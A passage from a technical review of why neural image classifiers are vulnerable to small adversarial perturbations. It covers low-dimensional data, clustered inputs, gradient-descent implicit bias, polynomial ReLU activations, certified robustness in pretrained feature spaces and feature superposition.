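In experiments with three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. The inputs were either points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions or MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. With smaller starting weights, attacks had to be larger to succeed, whether they were orthogonal to the data subspace or unrestricted. Smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. In tests on a handful of points in two dimensions, with all layers trained, both remedies moved the decision boundary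 away from the data, even in a five-layer network.

### Projecting the inputs

Another remedy is to project each input onto P before it enters the network. If Π is the projection and x lies in P, then

Π(x + δ) = x + Πδ,

so the part of the attack orthogonal to P disappears. The network needs no retraining, because its ordinary inputs stay the same. This resembles the projection that makes the readout's worst attack easier to find, except that it uses the data's subspace instead of the hidden directions. An attacker can still make changes within P.

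In practice, one has to estimate P. If there is no noise, d − ℓ linearly independent examples determine it exactly. Noise can tilt the estimate, and a tilt of 8 degrees lets through up to 14% of the length of an attack orthogonal to P. Keeping too many directions also lets part of such an attack through. In the CIFAR-10 example, 100 unnecessary directions leave a typical gradient of 0.13 outside P, compared with 0.70 without projection. Keeping too few directions can discard information about the label.

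*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses the network's structure at each input to estimate a subspace of directions that attacks use, in order to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Removing the part of each attack that lay in this subspace cut the attacks' success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. These attacks therefore concentrate in few directions, but the result doesn't show how those directions relate to the data.

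The argument about frozen weights can fail when the data are curved. A curve is locally one-dimensional, but it can bend through all d dimensions of the input space. No smaller flat subspace then contains it, and every direction receives some gradient. Using one standard method, Haldar and colleagues estimate a local dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues needed far more flat directions, 86 and 98, to capture 90% of the variance, as one would expect if the data curve. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether small attacks orthogonal to a curved surface always exist.

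Several defences from 2017 and 2018 project inputs onto a learned model of the data, which can be curved. Projecting onto the nearest point of a curved surface can lengthen an attack, which never happens with a flat one. On a circle of radius 1, for example, an attack of length 0.9 can move the projected point by 1.06.

### Data near a subspace

Real images don't lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues needed 216 principal components to capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 153 for MNIST. In CIFAR-10, the first 98 components hold 90% of the variance, and the other 2,974 share the remaining 10%. The average variance is therefore about 270 times higher along the first 98, so a linear predictor trained by gradient descent would fit the other directions roughly 270 times more slowly. Unlike in the exact-subspace case, training does change the weights in those directions,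 but a short run may barely change them. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) also defines the directions on and off the data surface by their variance, and links vulnerability to this kind of imbalance in variance.

Haldar and colleagues argue that longer training would solve the problem if the data lay exactly on a subspace. With the logistic loss, the trained part of the weights keeps growing while the frozen part stays the same, so the frozen part eventually becomes negligible. However, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. Raising the outputs from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did, so real training usually stops long before the frozen part becomes negligible.

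For data near a subspace, Haldar and colleagues find a cause of vulnerability that remains after training converges. The inputs they study form groups, each with its own small random shift, partly outside the main subspace. Every input in a group has the same label, so the shift helps predict the label on the training data. The network learns to use these shifts, and an attacker can imitate them.

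Extra dimensions are a much greater danger when attacks are limited in ℓ∞ norm than in ℓ2 norm. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the upper bound on the ℓ2 length of an off-subspace attack levels off at a value comparable to or somewhat larger than the bound for attacks within the subspace, while the corresponding ℓ∞ bound tends to zero. In simulations of this setting, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as expected if the network learns the off-subspace weights instead of keeping them from its random initialization.

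Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the number of pixels without adding information. Wider borders made a convolutional network easier to fool with ℓ2 attacks, until the effect levelled off. But every image had the same border, so the border added no differences between groups, and frozen weights could also explain the result. In another test, networks that told dogs from churches became more vulnerable as image resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels per side. That test used ℓ∞ attacks, whose maximum Euclidean length is five times greater at 320 pixels per side than at 64.

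Larger networks also seem to respond to far more directions than the data occupy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimates the set's dimension by counting its main directions of variance. The natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure, while a standard network's set has a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The second figure partly reflects how the set was sampled, because the search for these images started from random noise, which already varies in every direction. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, but even the most robust networks had sets of far higher dimension than natural images.

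### When low-dimensional data make robustness easier

Low-dimensional data can also help robustness. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) study inputs of the form x = φ(Az), where z is a vector of r numbers hidden from the learner, A is a d × r matrix, and φ is an increasing function, applied to each coordinate, with slope at least c. In one version of the model, z is drawn from one of two Gaussian distributions, and the label indicates which one.

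Their measure is the boundary risk, the probability that a classifier is right about an input but an attack can change its answer. For the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy, the proof gives

boundary risk ≤ ε / (c·√(2π)·σ_min(A)),

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector of latent numbers. Suppose that φ changes nothing, every input coordinate has variance 1 within each class, and A stretches all latent directions equally. Then σ_min(A) = √(d/r). With d = 300 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.40 for r = 300 and 0.04 for r = 3. As d/r grows, the most accurate classifier also becomes nearly the most robust, and the conflict between the two goals disappears.

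This happens because the latent numbers affect many coordinates. With d = 300 and r = 3, an attacker must move the input an ℓ2 distance of 10 to change one latent number by 1. A classifier benefits only if it combines the coordinates. If it uses only the first coordinate, its boundary risk stays above a positive constant that doesn't depend on d or r.

The protection therefore comes from signal strength, not from low dimension alone. If A preserved lengths, σ_min(A) would be 1 and the bound would not improve as d grew. This is the case in the multi-index theory with standard Gaussian inputs, which is why that theory keeps the attack budget constant as d grows. The result is consistent with the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, because it shows that a robust classifier exists, while they show that standard training can fail to find it.

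The most accurate classifier in this model uses A and φ directly. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that the analysis therefore assumes a known structure, and that it considers risks with unlimited data, not how a network learns its features. Javanmard and Mehrabi do cover one case where the learner doesn't know the structure. They prove that when φ is the identity, the boundary risk of an adversarially trained linear classifier also tends to zero if ε/σ_min(A) does. Weight outside the data subspace makes the classifier easier to attack without improving its predictions, so adversarial training removes it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier is accurate.

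In their condition for other linear classifiers, the effective size of the attack is multiplied by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of the weights' squared length that lies outside the subspace. If s = 0.99, the attack counts as ten times larger.

Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted Gaussian models with 1, 10 or 100 latent dimensions to MNIST zeros and sixes, and generated new digits from them. For one example from each model, the perturbation that fooled the most accurate classifier had Euclidean length 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. These are very large changes, since two images of this size can be at most 28 apart. The perturbations were designed against a separate neural network, so ones designed against the classifier itself might be smaller.

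### Weight on pure noise

When the data lie near a subspace and the other directions contain only noise, a learner with limited data can fit some of that noise as if it were signal. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much weight an adversarially trained linear classifier gives to the noise in this setting.

In the main benchmark, one coordinate carries the signal. Its mean is 2 or −2, depending on the class, and its standard deviation is 1. Another 32 coordinates are noise with standard deviation 0.15. The weights have length at most 1, and the attack budget is 0.25. Training uses the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin under attack is negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1, and is 0 for larger margins.

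With unlimited data, the best classifier gives the noise coordinates no weight. Wang and colleagues prove this for any positive attack budget, as long as some classifier that uses only the signal has a ramp risk below one half. In a finite sample, however, the noise is correlated with the labels by chance, and the fitted classifier uses the noise.

The signed mean is a simple estimator that averages y·x over the examples and rescales the result to length 1. For large samples, the variance of the noise weights is 28.05 times as high under ramp fitting as under the signed mean, so ramp fitting needs about 28 times as many examples to make the noise weights equally small. In 100 simulated datasets of 8,192 examples each, the variance ratio was 26.55.

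The ratio compares two estimators and does not measure accuracy loss. With 8,192 examples, the noise weights typically have a total length of about 0.025 under ramp fitting and 0.005 under the signed mean, both small next to the full length of 1. If the noise in those coordinates decreases, both lengths approach zero even though the ratio rises.

The ratio is the product of two factors, 5.36 and 5.23. The first arises because only 19% of the examples fall on the sloping part of the ramp, where they can influence the fit. The second arises because the length of the weight vector is limited. Moving some weight from the signal coordinate to the quieter noise coordinates weakens the signal but also makes the margin less variable. These effects partly cancel, so training limits such moves only weakly.

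The ratio is not a result of training for robustness either, since it is 70.10 when training uses no attacks and 13.67 when the attack budget is 0.5. It falls to 0.96, slightly in favour of ramp fitting, if the sloping part of the ramp is five times wider. Bad data also easily distort the signed mean. When 5% of the training examples had large shifts in their noise coordinates, all in a direction that matched the label, ramp fitting had less than 1% of the signed mean's excess risk on clean data.

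When the number of coordinates is fixed and the sample is large, the expected squared length of the noise weights under either estimator is proportional to the number of noise coordinates divided by the number of examples. Doubling the noise coordinates therefore doubles the data needed to keep this expected squared length the same, unless the signal direction is known in advance and the other weights can be set to zero.

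## What if the inputs come in clusters?

Inputs with the same label often form several distinct clusters. For example, a network that separates vehicles from animals must give cars, ships and aeroplanes the same label, although they look different. In such data, one hidden direction can be enough to predict every label but still be a poor choice for robustness.

### One direction or a hundred

Suppose there are K clusters, half of them in each class, and every input lies exactly at the centre of its cluster. The centres μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Add up the centres of the positive class, subtract those of the negative class, and rescale the result to length 1:

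u = (Σ₊ μⱼ − Σ₋ μⱼ)/√K

Then u·x is 1/√K for every positive input and −1/√K for every negative one, so the sign of u·x gives the correct label. An attacker with a budget of 1/√K can move every input to u·x = 0, where no function of u·x can tell the classes apart.

A rule that assigns each input to the nearest centre is much harder to defeat. Any two centres are √2 apart, so an attacker has to move an input half that distance, about 0.71, to reach the boundary between them. With K = 100, a perturbation of 0.1 is enough to defeat the single direction. At ε = 0.2 and with labels of ±1, the nearest-centre rule has an adversarial risk of 0, while every function of u·x has a risk of at least 1, no better than always predicting 0.

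The theorem about hidden directions doesn't apply because the independence assumption fails. The coordinates at right angles to u differ from cluster to cluster, so they are enough to identify the cluster and its label. If we delete u·x from every input, centres with opposite labels are still √(2 − 4/K) apart, or 1.4 for K = 100. A nearest-centre rule that ignores u therefore withstands attacks of length up to 0.70.

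The theorem also holds for clustered inputs, but with a larger subspace, as it does for correlated Gaussian inputs. If each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, the coordinates outside the span of the K centres contain only noise, and using them does not make any predictor more robust.

Using far fewer than K directions has a price. A projection onto r directions keeps at most r of the centres' total squared length, which is K. Averaged over all pairs of centres with opposite labels, the squared distance between their projections is then at most 2(r + 1)/K. At least one pair is no further apart than this average, and an attacker can move both of its members to the midpoint. No predictor that uses only r directions can therefore protect every centre against attacks of length

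√((r + 1)/(2K)).

For K = 100, this limit is 0.10 with one direction, 0.23 with ten, 0.50 with fifty and 0.71 with 99, so using the fewest features that predict well is the least robust choice here.

### Why gradient descent finds the fragile rule

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that standard training leads two-layer ReLU networks to a fragile solution on clustered data. In their units, the centres have length √d and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which is at most 1. If M is the largest dot product between two centres, ignoring its sign, the clusters have to satisfy

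K·(M + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10.

The condition requires the clusters to be few and nearly orthogonal. Up to logarithmic factors, it allows about √d clusters when σ = 1 and the centres point in random directions, and about d clusters when σ = 1/√d and the centres are exactly orthogonal. The constants make the actual limits much lower. At d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the second case allows nine clusters. Ten orthogonal clusters with σ = 1 would need about 50 million dimensions.

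The proof concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Earlier work had shown where this process leads once the average loss on n training examples falls below 1/n. The weights θ keep growing, but their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

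Frei and colleagues show that, with at least K·(ln d)² examples, every such stationary point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly but is vulnerable to the same attack. The attack moves each input along the direction u, with a sign that depends only on the input's label. If the centres are scaled to length 1, the attack's length is of order 1/(c√K), where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The attack works whatever the network's width and starting weights, as long as training reaches the required loss.

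A robust network also exists, with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has weights 4μⱼ, bias −2 and a readout weight equal to its cluster's label. At a cluster's centre, that cluster's neuron outputs 2 and the rest output zero. Frei and colleagues prove that flipping a typical prediction requires a perturbation with ℓ2 norm greater than an eighth of the centre's norm, however many clusters there are.

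The size of the weights suggests why training doesn't find this network. A neuron with weights w and readout weight v adds at least |v|‖w‖ to ½‖θ‖². If we ignore biases, one neuron per class, pointing along the sum of that class's centres, can satisfy all the constraints with ½‖θ‖² = √(2K). With one neuron per cluster, ½‖θ‖² is K. For K = 100, the two values are about 14 and 100. Gradient flow favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights, which is different from a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

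### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by ordinary gradient descent and keep the readout weights fixed, half positive and half negative. After a limited number of steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same holds for the negative neurons and negative centres. The network classifies almost every new input correctly, but a perturbation with length of order 1/√K can make it misclassify almost every input.

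The proof assumes exactly orthogonal cluster centres, a similar number of clusters in each class, very small starting weights and an input dimension d of at least order K¹⁰, where K is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is around ten billion dimensions, but the averaging also appeared in the paper's simulation with ten clusters and d = 3,072.

A robust readout can't compensate for such a first layer. Projected onto the two class sums, centres with opposite labels are only 2/√K apart, so every function of these two features fails against perturbations of norm 1/√K. The two-stage defence would therefore be no more robust than the single direction u, even with perfect adversarial training of the readout. Adversarial training of the first layer would at least penalise the averages, because their loss is high once ε exceeds 1/√K.

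Averaging can also occur in multi-index models. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies k hidden directions whose pairwise dot products all equal β. When β rises above a threshold of the form c/(c + k), the point where a neuron has learned the average of the directions changes from a saddle, which training can leave, to a minimum, which can trap the neuron. When the directions are orthogonal, about k·log k neurons are enough to find all of them.

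### Training on finer labels

To fix this, Li and colleagues tell the network which cluster each training example belongs to. The network then has one output per cluster, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. To predict the original label, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. Under the same assumptions but with longer training, they prove that each neuron aligns with a single centre. If inputs are scaled so that the centres have length 1, the resulting classifier withstands attacks of constant length, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

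The finer labels don't guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is still vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√K, because each neuron combines its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent happens not to reach that solution.

They compared both kinds of label on real images, using either the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or two groups of five classes. In one test, they trained new final layers on the features of a pretrained network. With two labels, each neuron's weights were about equally aligned with the average features of all five classes in its group. With ten labels, each neuron's weights aligned mainly with the average features of one class. In another test, they trained whole networks from scratch and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations. Networks trained on ten labels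 kept more accuracy than those trained on two, both on CIFAR-10 and in telling odd from even MNIST digits, as they did on the synthetic data.

These comparisons may understate the benefit because they added and subtracted the ten outputs without a softmax. Aligning each neuron with one centre helps little if the readout adds ReLU outputs without biases, because an attacker can slightly raise the outputs of all the opposing clusters at once. A perturbation of length 1/√(1 + K/2) is enough to defeat the network this way. That length is 0.41 for the ten synthetic clusters, compared with 0.32 for the averaging network and 0.71 for the nearest-centre rule. For K = 100, it is 0.14. The biases of −2 in Frei and colleagues' robust network prevent this attack by keeping small responses at zero, and the softmax has a similar effect.

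Finer labels are also far from a complete defence on real images. RobustBench's standard network, trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels, had 0.00% accuracy at ε = 0.5. Each class may contain many clusters without labels of their own.

### Changing the activation function

A different activation function can make neurons align with single clusters without any extra labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU (pReLU), which gives the network

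f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(wⱼ·x, 0)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network. With p > 1 and an input of length 1, each neuron's ReLU output is multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the neuron and the input, so a neuron responds strongly only to inputs close to its direction.

The class average is not close to any single input. With K = 100, its cosine with each of its 50 centres is only 0.14. A neuron pointing along it needs much larger weights as p grows, while a neuron pointing at one centre doesn't. Repeating the earlier calculation of the size of the weights gives:

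| p | One neuron per class | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 707 | 100 |

The two costs are equal at p = 2 for any K, and above that, separate neurons are cheaper.

Min and Vidal's own explanation concerns the early phase of training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. Each centre in a neuron's class pulls the neuron towards itself with a strength proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with two such centres. With p = 1, the two pulls are equal, so the neuron drifts towards the average. With p = 2, their ratio is 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of the cosines, so the neuron's relative alignment with the two centres doesn't change. With p = 3, the ratio is 9 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

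The higher power also protects the readout against many small changes. Adding 0.02 along each of 50 opposing centres raises the sum of their ReLU outputs by 1, but the sum of their cubes by only 0.0004. Min and Vidal prove that a network with one neuron per centre and a power p of at least 2 withstands attacks of length close to 0.71, while for a network of class averages the critical length is 1/√K. Both results require a large dimension or small noise.

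In 2024, it was a conjecture that training finds these two networks. Simulations and an analysis of early training on the exact centres supported it. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons learned class averages for p = 1 and single centres for p = 3. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for p = 1 with fixed readout weights.

Min and Vidal also tried pReLU networks on real images. When they trained a network to tell odd from even MNIST digits, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose with p, and its ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than with a ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain. In another experiment, they merged 256 categories of photographs into ten classes and passed the photographs through a frozen, pretrained network. Larger p improved both kinds of accuracy there too.

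### Proof for Gaussian clusters

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove the conjecture for p > 2. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes data as a set of Gaussian clusters. They first show that at an attack length of √2/2 (about 0.71), every classifier fails on a share of inputs at least as large as the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is half when the classes are equal. The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy is close to the nearest-centre rule and withstands attacks almost this long, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this setting.

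They then prove that gradient flow on a pReLU network, without any adversarial examples, gets close to the same limit. The theorem has several conditions:

- The centres are orthonormal, the noise is small and equal in all directions, and the training set has the same number of examples from each cluster.
- The loss is squared error, and the guarantee covers a limited period of training.
- The starting weights are extremely small, of order α^(8K) for noise of typical length α. With α = 0.1 and K = 10, that is about 10⁻⁸⁰.
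- Every centre has at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class.

Random starting weights in high dimensions don't meet the last condition, since they are almost equally far from every centre. In simulations, networks with random starting weights of about 10⁻⁷ still converged to the robust solution, though more slowly.

Other choices mattered more in experiments with 20 clusters. Training failed to find a robust classifier when the starting weights were large, which fits Melamed and colleagues' finding that leftover random weights make a network vulnerable to attack. It also failed without the division by ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹, although removing the division doesn't change which functions the network can represent. Training also failed with a deeper ReLU network and with a tanh network. The robustness therefore depends on a particular combination of data,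 activation function and starting weights.

### How long training takes

Results about where gradient flow converges don't necessarily show how long it takes to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU neurons, trained under the exponential loss on two examples, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust decision boundary, which is at 0, but it does so slowly. The boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while its denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. Except for a negligible set of starting weights, the distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

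Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but they prove the rate only for this small case. The rate doesn't carry over directly to Min and Vidal's theorem, because squared error has its minimum at finite weights and the theorem's training time, measured in continuous time rather than steps, grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The fragile solution can appear quickly. In Li and colleagues' analysis, feature averaging emerges within a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate.

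These proofs cover plain gradient descent or gradient flow, but most large networks are trained with other optimizers. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) characterizes the solutions that Adam and Muon tend to reach, and lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

### Clusters in pretrained features

Raw images rarely form neat Gaussian clusters, but the features of a pretrained network may come closer. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class and assign each new input to the class whose Gaussian fits best. If all the Gaussians are round and equally wide and the classes are equally common, this is the nearest-centre rule. When an input's features z are nearest to μ₁ and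 next nearest to μ₂, and the centres are equally far apart, the prediction can't change under any shift of the features shorter than

(‖z − μ₂‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖).

This limit is again 0.71 at an orthonormal centre. Dividing it by the pretrained network's local Lipschitz constant gives a limit on changes to the image.

The features don't have to follow the Gaussians exactly. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the true one, is at most τ, the certified accuracy falls by at most √(τ/2). The drop is at most 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02, but at 2 the bound allows a drop of 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

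On CIFAR-10, the method reached 90.1% ordinary accuracy. Its certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 78.2%, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 60.2%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, its certified accuracy at ε = 1 was 45.7%, below the 67.0% of a slower method based on diffusion models.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant instead of proving an upper bound on it, so their certificates don't guarantee robustness. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. Their pretrained network had also been adversarially fine-tuned before they adjusted it to produce more Gaussian features. Part of the robustness therefore comes from adversarial training of the features, which the two-stage defence does not include.

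## Do the features of deep networks meet these conditions?

The theory of the two-stage defence describes a single layer of features. In this setting, the label depends on a few directions of the input, the layer has enough neurons to cover them, and an attack of length ε changes each neuron's input by at most ε. But a deep network computes its features through many layers, and it may have to fit more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

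### How overlapping features help an attacker

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose feature i has the value xᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and a layer holds the sum h of all the xᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product

vⱼ·h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It would vanish if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but there are too many of them for that. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, meaning most are zero on any one input. But an attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the interference adds up.

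For example, suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible. The squared dot products of one feature's direction with all 100 directions, including its own, then add up to 100/20 = 5. The readout of that feature is linear in the features' values, so an attack of ℓ2 length ε on those values can move it by up to √5·ε, or about 2.2ε, compared with ε if every feature had its own dimension. This attack typically changes each of the other 99 features by only 0.09ε, but together those changes cause four fifths of the movement. An ℓ∞ attack, which can change every feature by the full ε, can move the readout by up to 21ε.

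Three features in two dimensions are enough to cause a mistake. Let the correct label be the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let the network give class j the score vⱼ·h. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, consider the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71).

The input (0.6, 1, 0) gets scores of 0.6, 1 and −0.28, so the network correctly chooses class 2. Class 2's lead over class 1 is x₂ − x₁ − 1.41x₃, which depends on x₃ even though x₃ doesn't affect whether x₁ or x₂ is larger. An attack of length 0.2 changes the input to (0.7, 0.9, 0.14) and brings the scores for classes 1 and 2 to 0.8. A slightly longer attack makes the network choose class 1, although x₂ is still clearly the largest. With three separate dimensions, the attack would need a length of 0.28 and would end at (0.8, 0.8,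 0), where the correct label changes too.

Overlap does not always help the attacker. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the score of class j is 1.5xⱼ minus half the sum of all three features. The largest feature then always gets the highest score, so no attack can cause a mistake without changing the correct label. With K features, this arrangement works only when the layer has K − 1 dimensions, because finding which feature is largest requires K − 1 differences and a narrower layer cannot keep them all.

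### Changing the amount of superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether more superposition makes a network more vulnerable. Its small models compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them with a ReLU layer. A model can store more features at a tolerable error when they are sparser, so sparsity controls the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying the share of inputs on which each feature is active from 100% to 10%.

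The attacker changed the input by up to 10% of its average Euclidean length to try to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension. Under another attack, which targets one output feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. The main exception to the trend was that vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, so that each feature interfered with only one other.

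Sparser inputs could themselves change how easy a model is to attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that they should make the model look safer, because fewer ReLUs are active. The models they trained adversarially at the same sparsity levels stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. Robust models were often safer than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters too.

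### Predicting the attack from the features

Stevinson and colleagues used a task like the three-class example. Each class has one or more input coordinates, and the correct label is the class whose coordinates have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes and then computes a score for each class. The correct label can be recomputed after an attack, so a prediction counts as a mistake only if it is wrong for the perturbed input.

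Let E be the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and let w_s and w_t be the weights that score the current class and the attacker's target class. The difference between the two scores is linear in the input, so the best ℓ2 attack points along Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A gradient search on a linear network ought to find roughly this direction, so the match is not strong evidence about deep networks.

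When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks caused a real mistake. Narrower layers were much less robust. The table shows accuracy under attacks of size 0.2.

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

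Part of the decline may instead come from the number of classes, which increases with each row while the layer's width stays fixed. With more classes, the two largest sums are more often close together.

Correlations between features determine which attacks work. Features that are often active together interfere often, so training tends to arrange them to reduce that interference. When all features were independent, models trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one model also fooled another. This rose to 33% when features were active in pairs, and to 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, because every model then learned nearly the same arrangement.

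The independence assumption allows the hidden coordinates to depend on one another, so these correlations do not in themselves violate it. The narrow layer does depart from the theory, because with six classes the label depends on five differences, and a two-dimensional layer loses three of them. A readout can partly compensate for this loss on sparse inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that aren't sparse.

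### Does superposition make image classifiers vulnerable?

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. Most were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. For each successful attack, they compared its estimated effects on the class scores with the effects predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores any successful attack must change. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255.

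| Dimensions of the layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of predicted and estimated effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the attacks well in narrow layers and poorly in wide ones. This is partly geometric, because in two dimensions few directions are available to an attack that favours the target class. In ten dimensions the overlaps are so small that they predict little effect on the other classes.

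The last column matters more for robustness. As the layer widened, overlap fell by four fifths, but accuracy under attack hardly changed, and the share of correct predictions that survived an attack fell from 20% to 15%. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues present the flat accuracy under attack as evidence that attacks do not succeed merely because a narrow network has less capacity. But the result also shows that removing most of the overlap in this layer did not make the networks robust, although superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still matter.

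Stevinson and colleagues show experimentally that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but they leave open whether it is necessary. They expect superposition to matter most where capacity is scarce, and perhaps less elsewhere. However, superposition does not always make a network vulnerable, since the example with directions 120 degrees apart has superposition but no vulnerability.

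Training can also make a wide layer effectively narrow. In transformers with 384-dimensional features, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and estimated effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore have opposite effects, because it also shrinks the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues found dangerous when data lie on a subspace.

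### Measuring superposition in a trained network

Gorton and Lewis studied full-size ResNet18 image classifiers, some of them adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. At a given number of directions, the rebuilt activations had smaller errors in more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Multi-step attacks raised the average number of active features per image in the last block from 126 to 351, but single-step attacks raised it only to 128.

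*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives reasons to be cautious about such estimates. Sparse autoencoders can split one feature of the network into several. On several common tests, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones. A lower reconstruction error could therefore mean that adversarial training made the activations simpler in some other way. The rise from 126 to 351 may also partly reflect how the autoencoder handles unfamiliar activations.

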